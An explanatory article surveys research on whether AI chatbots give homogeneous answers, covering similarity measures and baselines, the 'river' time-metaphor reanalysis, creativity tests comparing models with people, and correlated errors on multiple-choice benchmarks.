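# Do AI chatbots converge on facts, values, tone or phrasing?

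## What it means for chatbots to converge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to written requests in ordinary language. Competing companies build them, yet people who use more than one often remark that the answers are much the same. Researchers call this convergence or homogeneity. Both words cover several kinds of similarity that don't always occur together. Two chatbots may, for example, give the same facts in different tones, or share a tone but disagree about what a person ought to do.

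*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on chatbot training, gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The short one is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has a title, headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. It also advises against late caffeine and recommends a dark room, but it suggests a regular wake time instead of a regular bedtime. It adds morning light, less alcohol and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists.

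Whether these two answers "converge" depends on the level at which one compares them.

| Level | Two chatbots agree when | The two sleep answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual content | they make the same claims about the world | Partly agree: caffeine, darkness and regular hours appear in both |
| Standard answers | they fall back on the same reply where many would be acceptable, such as a refusal, a hedge or an account of both sides | Differ: only the long one points to a clinician |
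| Values | their answers favour the same things when two goods compete | Unknown: the question forces no such choice |
| Tone and layout | they share a manner and an arrangement on the page | Differ: one plain sentence against a sectioned guide |
| Grammar and wording | they use the same sentence patterns and the same words | Mostly differ: both give instructions, but the long one often drops the verb |

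Two chatbots that give identical sleep tips could still differ in their values. If a user asks whether to take a better-paid job that means working nights, one might put health first and the other the family's income. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader distinction between content, the meaning of an answer, and form, the way it is written. Content includes facts, standard answers and values, while form includes tone, layout, grammar and wording. The two can overlap, since a refusal often comes in a stock phrase and then counts as both.

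### True answers and acceptable answers

Agreement between chatbots means little when the facts determine the answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by how many correct answers they have and how far those answers can be checked. One of its examples is "How many divisors does 196 have?" If ten chatbots all answer nine, arithmetic is enough to explain the match, without a theory about how the companies built them. The chatbots may still use different methods to reach that answer.

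Another of their examples is "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has about twenty correct answers. Two chatbots that each picked one of twenty countries independently and with equal probability would agree only about once in twenty tries. If ten chatbots all answer "Mexico", correctness alone can't explain their agreement. People might also favour Mexico, though, and a chatbot trained on human writing would then reproduce that habit. Shared errors, where two models give the same wrong answer, are informative for a similar reason. A question with one right answer usually has many wrong ones, so correctness can't explain why both models chose the same one.

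Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of sameness depends on the purpose of the request, because users want uniformity in facts and safety but variety in creative work and in the portrayal of different groups and cultures. A single request can call for both. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, every chatbot should give the same drug interactions and avoid the same dangerous doses, but the range of treatments suggested should be wide.

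### How companies make a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, which a company trains only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for one openly published family of models, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model on example conversations, which teaches it to answer the question and stop. Preference optimization then trains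 the model on comparisons between whole replies. Raters might see two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old and mark the better one, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Lambert notes that other AI models now do much of this rating. Recent training methods, including Olmo 3's, add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

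The finished chatbot still writes one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. If a model gives "river" a probability of 80% and "thief" 20% after "Time is a", it will choose "river" about 40 times in 50 tries. A setting called temperature (*T*) makes the probabilities less or more even by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change, and at *T* = 0.5 the probability of "river" rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

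So one answer from each chatbot is poor evidence of whether they converge. Two copies of the 80/20 model would still disagree on 32% of tries (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Researchers therefore collect many answers to each prompt. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per topic from each of 15 models.

The worry behind such studies predates ChatGPT. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmland where one disease can destroy the only crop. In their model of hiring, two firms can hire worse candidates when they share a ranking, even though that ranking is more accurate than either firm's own. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended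 the idea to systems that share only components, such as training data. Their main example is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all screen résumés with similar software.

Chatbots share many components, but this does not guarantee that they behave alike, so convergence has to be measured. Ettinger and colleagues describe their own model's pretraining text as coming from largely the same types of sources that other open recipes use. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on one shared foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation.

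### Similarity, baselines and effective numbers

The most common measure is embedding similarity. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts on related subjects tend to get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) each have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.

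A single similarity score cannot show which level the similarity comes from. Qiu and colleagues give a pair of answers to a question about linear graphs, which are points joined in a row. One answer allows each end point a single connection. The other requires two connections at every point, which describes a closed loop and contradicts that answer's own example. The pair scored 0.852. Human raters gave it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

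The score also works better for some questions than others. Jain and colleagues compared several automatic measures with people's judgements of whether two answers differed meaningfully. Embeddings had a correlation of 0.82 with those judgements on questions with many right answers but only 0.43 on questions with exactly one, presumably because the embeddings reflected changes of wording that people ignored. Each figure comes from just 15 pairs of answers, so the gap is suggestive at best.

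Even an accurate similarity score needs a baseline, the score one would expect without any convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, so 0.80 looks high by comparison. They also compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one likening time to a river and another to a thief. The median there was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, so 0.80 is only 0.08 to 0.10 above this second baseline. Much of the 0.69 gap between 0.80 and the first baseline therefore comes from both answers addressing the same question. Exactly how much is unknown, because the answers behind the second baseline also came from chatbots, which may share a writing style. Separating the two effects would require human answers to the same prompts.

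Human answers can also serve as a baseline, to test the separate claim that chatbots are more alike than people are. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used teaching materials written by people as its baseline. Across six models, embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher than the human level for mathematics problems and 27% to 50% higher for feedback on essays.

For outcomes that can be counted, the baseline may be the product of the separate rates. If two screening programs each reject 10% of applicants, independently of each other, both will reject the same person 1% of the time. If both programs instead reject the same 5% of applicants, the observed rate is five times the expected one. Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization with this ratio of observed to expected rates, where 1 means no more overlap than the separate failure rates would produce by chance.

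The effective number measures variety directly, once someone has sorted the answers into kinds. It is the number of equally common answers that would be as diverse as the answers observed. It equals *e* raised to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* is the Shannon entropy and *p* is each answer's share of the replies. If three answers each have a third of the replies, the effective number is 3. If "river" has 80% and "thief" and "weaver" have 10% each, *H* is 0.64 and the effective number is 1.9.

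That 1.9 is close to the 2 that two equally common answers would give. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the most common answer, which is 80% in the first case and 50% in the second. The effective number also depends on how a labeller groups the replies. One who files "ocean" and "tide" under "river" will get a lower number than one who keeps them separate.

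### One model repeating itself and two models alike

An effective number for a pool of answers from several chatbots combines intra-model repetition, where one chatbot gives similar answers when asked the same thing many times, with inter-model homogeneity, where different chatbots give similar answers to the same prompt. The terms come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the study that made the subject prominent.

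Two imaginary models, each completing "Time is a …" many times over, show why the two need separate measurements.

| Model A | Model B | Effective number, each model | Effective number, pool | Pool ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "river" | always "thief" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "river" or "thief", half each | "river" or "thief", half each | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| always "river" | always "river" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
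| "river" or "thief", half each | "weaver" or "fire", half each | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first two rows have equally diverse pools, with an effective number of 2, but they differ in how far the models converge. When A always answers "river" and B always answers "thief", each model repeats itself completely and their answers never match each other. When both models give each word half the time, they have converged fully, because an answer from A matches an answer from B half the time, which is as often as it matches another answer from A.

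The pool's effective number divided by that of a single model measures how much the models differ. With two models, the ratio ranges from 1, when their answers follow the same distribution, to 2, when their answers never overlap. If one model's answers are more varied than the other's, the single-model number is the exponential of their average entropy. Ecologists use the same kind of calculation to distinguish a forest where every plot holds many species from one where each plot holds a single species but the species differs between plots. Schaeffer and colleagues apply it to embeddings of chatbot answers.

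The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose both models begin in the second row, and each company then retrains its model for consistency, so that A always gives "river" and B always gives "thief". A person who uses only one of them now gets half the variety. The models no longer converge at all, but the pool's effective number is still 2.

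## Comparisons of whole answers to open-ended questions

Much of the evidence that chatbots converge comes from comparing whole answers. Researchers give the same open-ended request to many models, embed every answer and average the similarity between pairs of answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare answers from the same model and answers from different models.

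### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues drew their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They started with 37,426 short English requests, used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 that allow more than one good answer, and named this set Infinity-Chat. Of these requests, 58% ask for creative content, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 15% for ideas, and a request can belong to more than one category.

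More than 70 models then answered 100 of these requests, all of which people had confirmed were open-ended. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The top-p setting limits each choice of token to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. The main results cover 25 of the models, the strongest or largest from the major families.

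Fifty answers to one request make 1,225 pairs, and their average similarity measures how much a model repeats itself. This average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Some answers also shared exact phrases. To describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, beginning with "Empower Your Journey" and ending with "Transform Yourself". The motto is weaker evidence of convergence, because Alibaba built both models and short answers coincide easily. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people who complete the phrase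 "as busy as a …" will often give the same answer too.

Another test measured how much the models' answers mix. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 that were most alike and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If no model's answers resembled another's, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them, 50 drawn at random would come from about 22 models, since each model has roughly a one-in-eight chance of not being drawn. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but it is hard to interpret because nobody has worked out what number to expect from models that write independently but address the same request.

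Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of alternative answers, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair. The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, so the similarity between models may not be explained by every model finding the best answers. Reward models, which score replies during preference optimization, matched the average human rating less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a reward model can therefore push a chatbot towards one of several equally good answers, but they did not train any models to test this.

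### One dominant metaphor

The best-known example in the paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They saw two clusters, a larger one of answers that compared time to a river and a smaller one of answers that compared it to a weaver.

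Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this example in September 2026. They collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and used the same embedding model. To see whether time was typical, they added eleven other topics, such as love, silence and food, and fixed the list before collecting data. They also obtained 2,150 original time metaphors from Jiang and colleagues, written by 43 models whose weights anyone can download. The published picture shows a different selection of 25 models.

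They first found that the two-dimensional picture captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the new answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and about 18% of the variation among the original ones. Capturing 90% of the variation in the new answers took 60 to 110 dimensions. Answers that are far apart in the full embedding can therefore appear side by side in the picture. Even so, the new time metaphors formed about six visible groups instead of two.

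Schaeffer and colleagues next ran three clustering algorithms on more detailed versions of the embeddings. The algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original answers, so the number depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. When the researchers sampled 750 original answers at a time to match the size of their own set, two of the three algorithms found three clusters or fewer. The clustering is therefore weak evidence against the two-cluster description.

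The stronger evidence comes from reading the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record everything each answer compares time to. An answer can contain several comparisons, so the shares of answers that make each comparison add up to more than 100%.

| Time is compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
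| a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Neither set has a second cluster. The river is by far the most common comparison in both, followed by 37 rarer ones in the new answers and 144 in the original ones. To check the labels, another instance of the model labelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the list of labels. For all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the original ones, the main comparison it identified was among those already recorded for that answer. No person checked the labels in this way, but "river" is easy to recognise.

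Many of the rarer comparisons come from a few models that offer the user several metaphors to choose from. Five of the 15 models wrote all 132 of these answers, out of 750 new answers in total. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never occur in an answer that offers just one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.9, against 6.2 for the full set.

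Schaeffer and colleagues correct the original description of the answers, but they do not dispute that the answers concentrate on the river metaphor. A pool in which 90% of answers contain one metaphor is arguably less varied than a pool split between two. The reanalysis also shows that time is a favourable example for the original claim. Of the twelve topics tested, time produced the most similar answers within a single model and the third most similar across all models.

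The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that use it in 80% or 90% of their answers may draw on a narrower range of metaphors than people do, or people may use it just as often. Researchers can't tell which is true by counting only chatbots' metaphors.

### A baseline for answers to the same prompt

The time metaphors are answers to only one prompt, so the broader claim depends on the similarity scores across all the prompts and on the baseline they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The answers in such a pair are about unrelated subjects. For example, one might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

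Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline uses pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. They drew the pairs from the 43 models' original answers to 50 of the prompts and identified different ideas in two ways. In the first, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers to each prompt, and they kept only pairs from different groups. This risks circularity because the grouping and the similarity score both rely on embeddings. In the second, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one core idea. The two methods gave similar median similarity scores, but the shares of pairs scoring above 0.8 differed more.

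| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model, any ideas | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row is from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. Same-prompt pairs pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (61% compared with 32% or 20%). So an effect remains under the stricter baseline, but it is far smaller than in the comparison with unrelated prompts.

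That remaining effect is mainly evidence of repetition, because the 61% comes from comparing answers from the same model. Comparing the between-model averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the different-idea medians of 0.70 and 0.72 gives a rough measure of convergence between models. The least similar pairs of models score about the same as two answers with different ideas, and the most similar pairs score about 0.1 higher. The two sets of figures come from different selections of models, so small gaps between them mean little.

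The different-idea pairs are an imperfect baseline in other ways too. People who write independently sometimes have the same idea, so a baseline that leaves out every such match is too low. A style that the chatbots share could instead make it too high. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for an effect of style in answers to different prompts. Pairs from one model scored 0.111 and pairs from two models 0.109, so a model's own style adds almost nothing when the subjects differ. But a style common to all the models would raise both figures, and style might matter more when the subject is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

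### Changing the prompt

Users could avoid the similarity without waiting for companies to train different models if it came only from how people usually prompt and sample the current ones. Jiang and colleagues tried sampling with a temperature of 2, which gives unusual tokens a better chance, and min-p, which removes nonsensical tokens by dropping those much less likely than the most likely one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that companies need to change how they train models.

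Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about the others. They also question whether min-p increases variety at all, because they found no advantage over ordinary sampling in the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected.

They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on the same twelve topics and 15 models. One asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. A third told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and choose a different one.

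They measured the effect with effective rank, which applies the effective-number formula to directions in the embedding. Each direction's share of the total variation replaces an answer's share of the replies, so a higher effective rank means that the answers spread in more directions. The poet prompt raised it from 17 to 29 within the average model and from 44 to 120 for all answers together, but only from 6.5 to 8.1 among the models' average answers. The rewording thus made each model's answers far more varied but moved the models only a little further apart. Measured by the average distance between answers, the models did not move apart at all.

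It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 again sorted answers by core idea. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.39). Claude Fable 5 also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the reworded answers, against 20% of the ordinary ones, so the comparison omits many answers that the rewording may have changed most. Some of the extra spread in the embeddings could therefore come from more varied vocabulary. Longer answers can't explain the spread, since the poet prompt produced the shortest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

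*Artificial Hivemind* exists in two versions that differ on the disputed points. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the stronger one, which describes "just two primary clusters" and concludes that the solution has to come from training. In the milder version, Jiang and colleagues describe two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture and call the random pairs a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline. They also say that sampling methods are an important part of the solution and that training is another part. Both versions report the same similarity figures. In the milder version, Jiang and colleagues concede much of the criticism, but they do not cite the reanalysis, so they may not be replying to it.

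### Comparing models with people

Human answers are available for comparison on more restricted tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not inflate the measured similarity.

In the Alternative Uses Test, a person or model lists unusual uses for a common object. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, a plain-language account of the study, gives the example of using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter. In Forward Flow, they start from one word and add up to 20 more, each the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett chose these tests because short lists leave little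 room for shared habits of grammar and layout, which could make long stories look alike even if their content differed.

They measured distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means more varied answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |
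| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |

On all three tests, the models' answers were much more alike than people's, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Statisticians usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Individually, the models did about as well as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. One model's answers would therefore look creative on their own, and a reader would notice the lack of variety only by comparing several models.

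The last row of the table is a check for similarities of form. The models' first lists of uses were wordier than the human ones, so Wenger and Kenett rewrote the instructions until the lengths roughly matched, which changed the result very little. They then kept only single-word uses, which rules out shared sentence structure as a cause. The gap between models and people fell from 0.279 to 0.142. Wenger and Kenett conclude that the similarity is in the substance of the answers, and the remaining gap supports them. The fall suggests that form contributed too, although removing the longer uses also removed some of the ideas.

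They also compared five versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, to see how much more models differ when they come from different companies. The average distance within the family was 0.441, against 0.445 between models from different companies on the same enlarged set of objects. By this measure, switching to another company's model added hardly any more variety than switching to another version of Llama. But with so few models, the statistical test was very unlikely to detect a modest difference.

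Changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, helped somewhat. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The distance on Alternative Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so the request for creativity may not account for all of the increase.

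The 102 people took part online, and the human figures could be wrong if some of them had used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett therefore compared their answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were broadly similar overall, though somewhat more varied on Alternative Uses and somewhat less varied on the other two tests. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about models and people.

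This comparison is better evidence of convergence than the Infinity-Chat scores because it shows how much variety people produce under the same instructions. But it covers a much narrower range of requests. Few people ask a chatbot for ten unrelated nouns, and the seven models form only 21 pairs to compare.

### Changes from 2023 to 2026

These comparisons each treat their models as a single group and don't test whether newer models are more alike than older ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released by 12 developers between March 2023 and July 2026, using the Alternative Uses test with ten objects and the 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat. It divided the release dates into nine successive periods and, within each period, compared only models from different developers.

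On Alternative Uses, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, which are realistic requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the decline since 2025. To check that no single model caused the trend, Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per developer in each period. The distance declined every time on both sets of prompts.

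Their figures also show why a similarity of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. A distance of 0.32 to 0.34 is a similarity of 0.66 to 0.68, whereas Jiang and colleagues found 0.71 to 0.82 between models on the same 100 prompts. The studies tested different models, but they also used different embedding models, each with its own scale, so a threshold chosen for one embedding model does not apply to another.

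Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model and prompt, so they could not tell whether models had become more alike or each had become more repetitive. Suppose two early models both compare time to a river 80% of the time and to a thief 20% of the time, while their successors both choose the river 95% of the time and the thief 5%. One answer from each model would match 68% of the time for the early pair and 90.5% of the time for the later pair. The measured distance would fall because each model had become more repetitive, even though the two models in each pair used the comparisons at identical rates.

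Qiu and colleagues report a similar result for models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's own answers became more alike, but different models did not become more like one another. They used 25 measures of content and form, which may explain part of the disagreement with Patel and colleagues. The evidence that models have become more repetitive is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, which is in line with the earlier results of Jiang and colleagues, though the prompts were different.

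The decline on Alternative Uses could also come partly from layout. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control for its length or organisation. If newer models' lists have become more alike in length and explanations, the distances between them could fall even if the proposed uses differ as much as before.

### What a similarity score leaves out

The river metaphors and the iPhone descriptions show similarity at different levels. Models that compare time to a river share an idea, which they may express in many ways, while models that write "Elevate your iPhone with our" share a phrase. A similarity score does not separate the two. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the score and its 0.8 threshold are only modest guides to whether two answers express the same idea.

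Embedding similarity can also miss a disagreement, as with the two contradictory answers about linear graphs, so a high score does not show that two chatbots favour the same values. A low score does not show that their styles differ either, because Qiu and colleagues found that whole-answer embeddings barely reflect form.

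## Scored tests of shared factual mistakes

Questions with one right answer allow a stricter test, which looks for shared errors. Agreement across all questions is less useful because it rises with accuracy. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on four-option questions and pick at random among the three wrong options when they err. If each gets 60% right, they agree on about 41% of the questions. If each gets 90% right, they agree on about 81%, even though their mistakes are still independent. Researchers therefore look at the questions both models missed. This can reveal shared mistakes, but it doesn't show whether chatbots offer the same range of true claims.

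### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Both draw on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

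| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models choose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both models come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both share a base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

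The expected rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On Helm, it predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The prediction rises to 62% if the models share a company, and to 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each had a slightly larger effect than that increase in accuracy.

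Some models' wrong answers match too closely to be a coincidence. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but the models seem more likely to share an undisclosed origin than to have converged independently.

The models on these leaderboards are also old. They include Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

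### How often two models are wrong together

Many studies record only whether two models miss the same question, without checking whether they give the same wrong answer. This joint error rate depends on each model's own error rate and on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this identity:

joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

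Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *r* is the correlation between their errors when each answer counts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, which equals *r* multiplied by the two standard deviations.

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. The standard deviations of the errors are 0.30 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 2.0 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The more accurate model then shares about half of its mistakes with the other one, up from a tenth if the errors were independent. The joint rate can't exceed 5%, the more accurate model's own error rate. It reaches that limit at a correlation of 0.69, so one model can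 share all of its mistakes with the other even when the correlation is well below 1.

A positive correlation between two models' errors does not by itself show that the models resemble each other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models independently miss 5% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones. Each model has an overall error rate of 25%. Both are wrong on 10.25% of the questions, compared with the 6.25% expected if all the questions were equally hard, so their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

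In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to remove the effect of difficulty on the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli then grouped the pairs by how much people had disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within each group. This kept the differences in difficulty but broke any other link between the models' errors, and the mean correlation fell to 0.06. But the pairs that people disagree about are not always the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the 0.39 than this test suggests.

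On the same task, the models' errors were more alike than people's. At a correlation of 0.39, nine models provide as much information as 2.2 independent voters, because 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8 independent voters, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. On two other sets of sentences, the models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 voters and the people 4.8 and 4.0. The human figures are rough, because Kohli drew labels from a pool rather than tracking individuals, and the same pool supplied the correct answers. The task also tests reading more than factual knowledge.

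Using models from different companies did little to make the errors independent. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models with public weights, using probes, which are simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The mean error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted was 8.9% across families, only slightly below the 9.8% within families, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher across families. The rate of shared errors also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate partner can cancel the gain from a lower correlation.

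### Results on newer models

Newer models still tend to miss the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The mean error correlation was 0.53 on MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, and 0.25 on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. Whether two models came from the same company again made little difference. In a smaller group of 15 models, the mean correlation on a mix of easier tests was 0.53 for pairs from the same company and 0.46 for pairs from different companies. On a harder one, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen did not measure whether models that missed the same question gave the same wrong answer.

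All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, but each of 130 GPQA questions had a correct answer from at least one of the 52 models with complete results. GPQA's multiple-choice format probably explains much of this difference. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so in a large group at least one model will usually be right by luck. When Chen removed the options and had five language models grade the replies, every model missed the same 10 of 79 GPQA questions. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate how often chatbots all miss the same question.

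In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study. The models included recent ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some much older ones. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than either figure from Kim and colleagues, but the studies may have calculated agreement differently. Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline, and their average may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic.

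They also found that the models grouped by ability rather than by company. This result is weak evidence about shared mistakes because the researchers measured agreement on all the questions, so accurate models would group together simply by being right.

### Mistakes that models repeat

A model may give a wrong answer once by chance or repeat it nearly every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked for repeated mistakes that GPT-4.1 shared with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. Each model answered every question at least ten times, and Ding compared their most common answers.

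| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 missed | Same wrong answer | Rate | Expected rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
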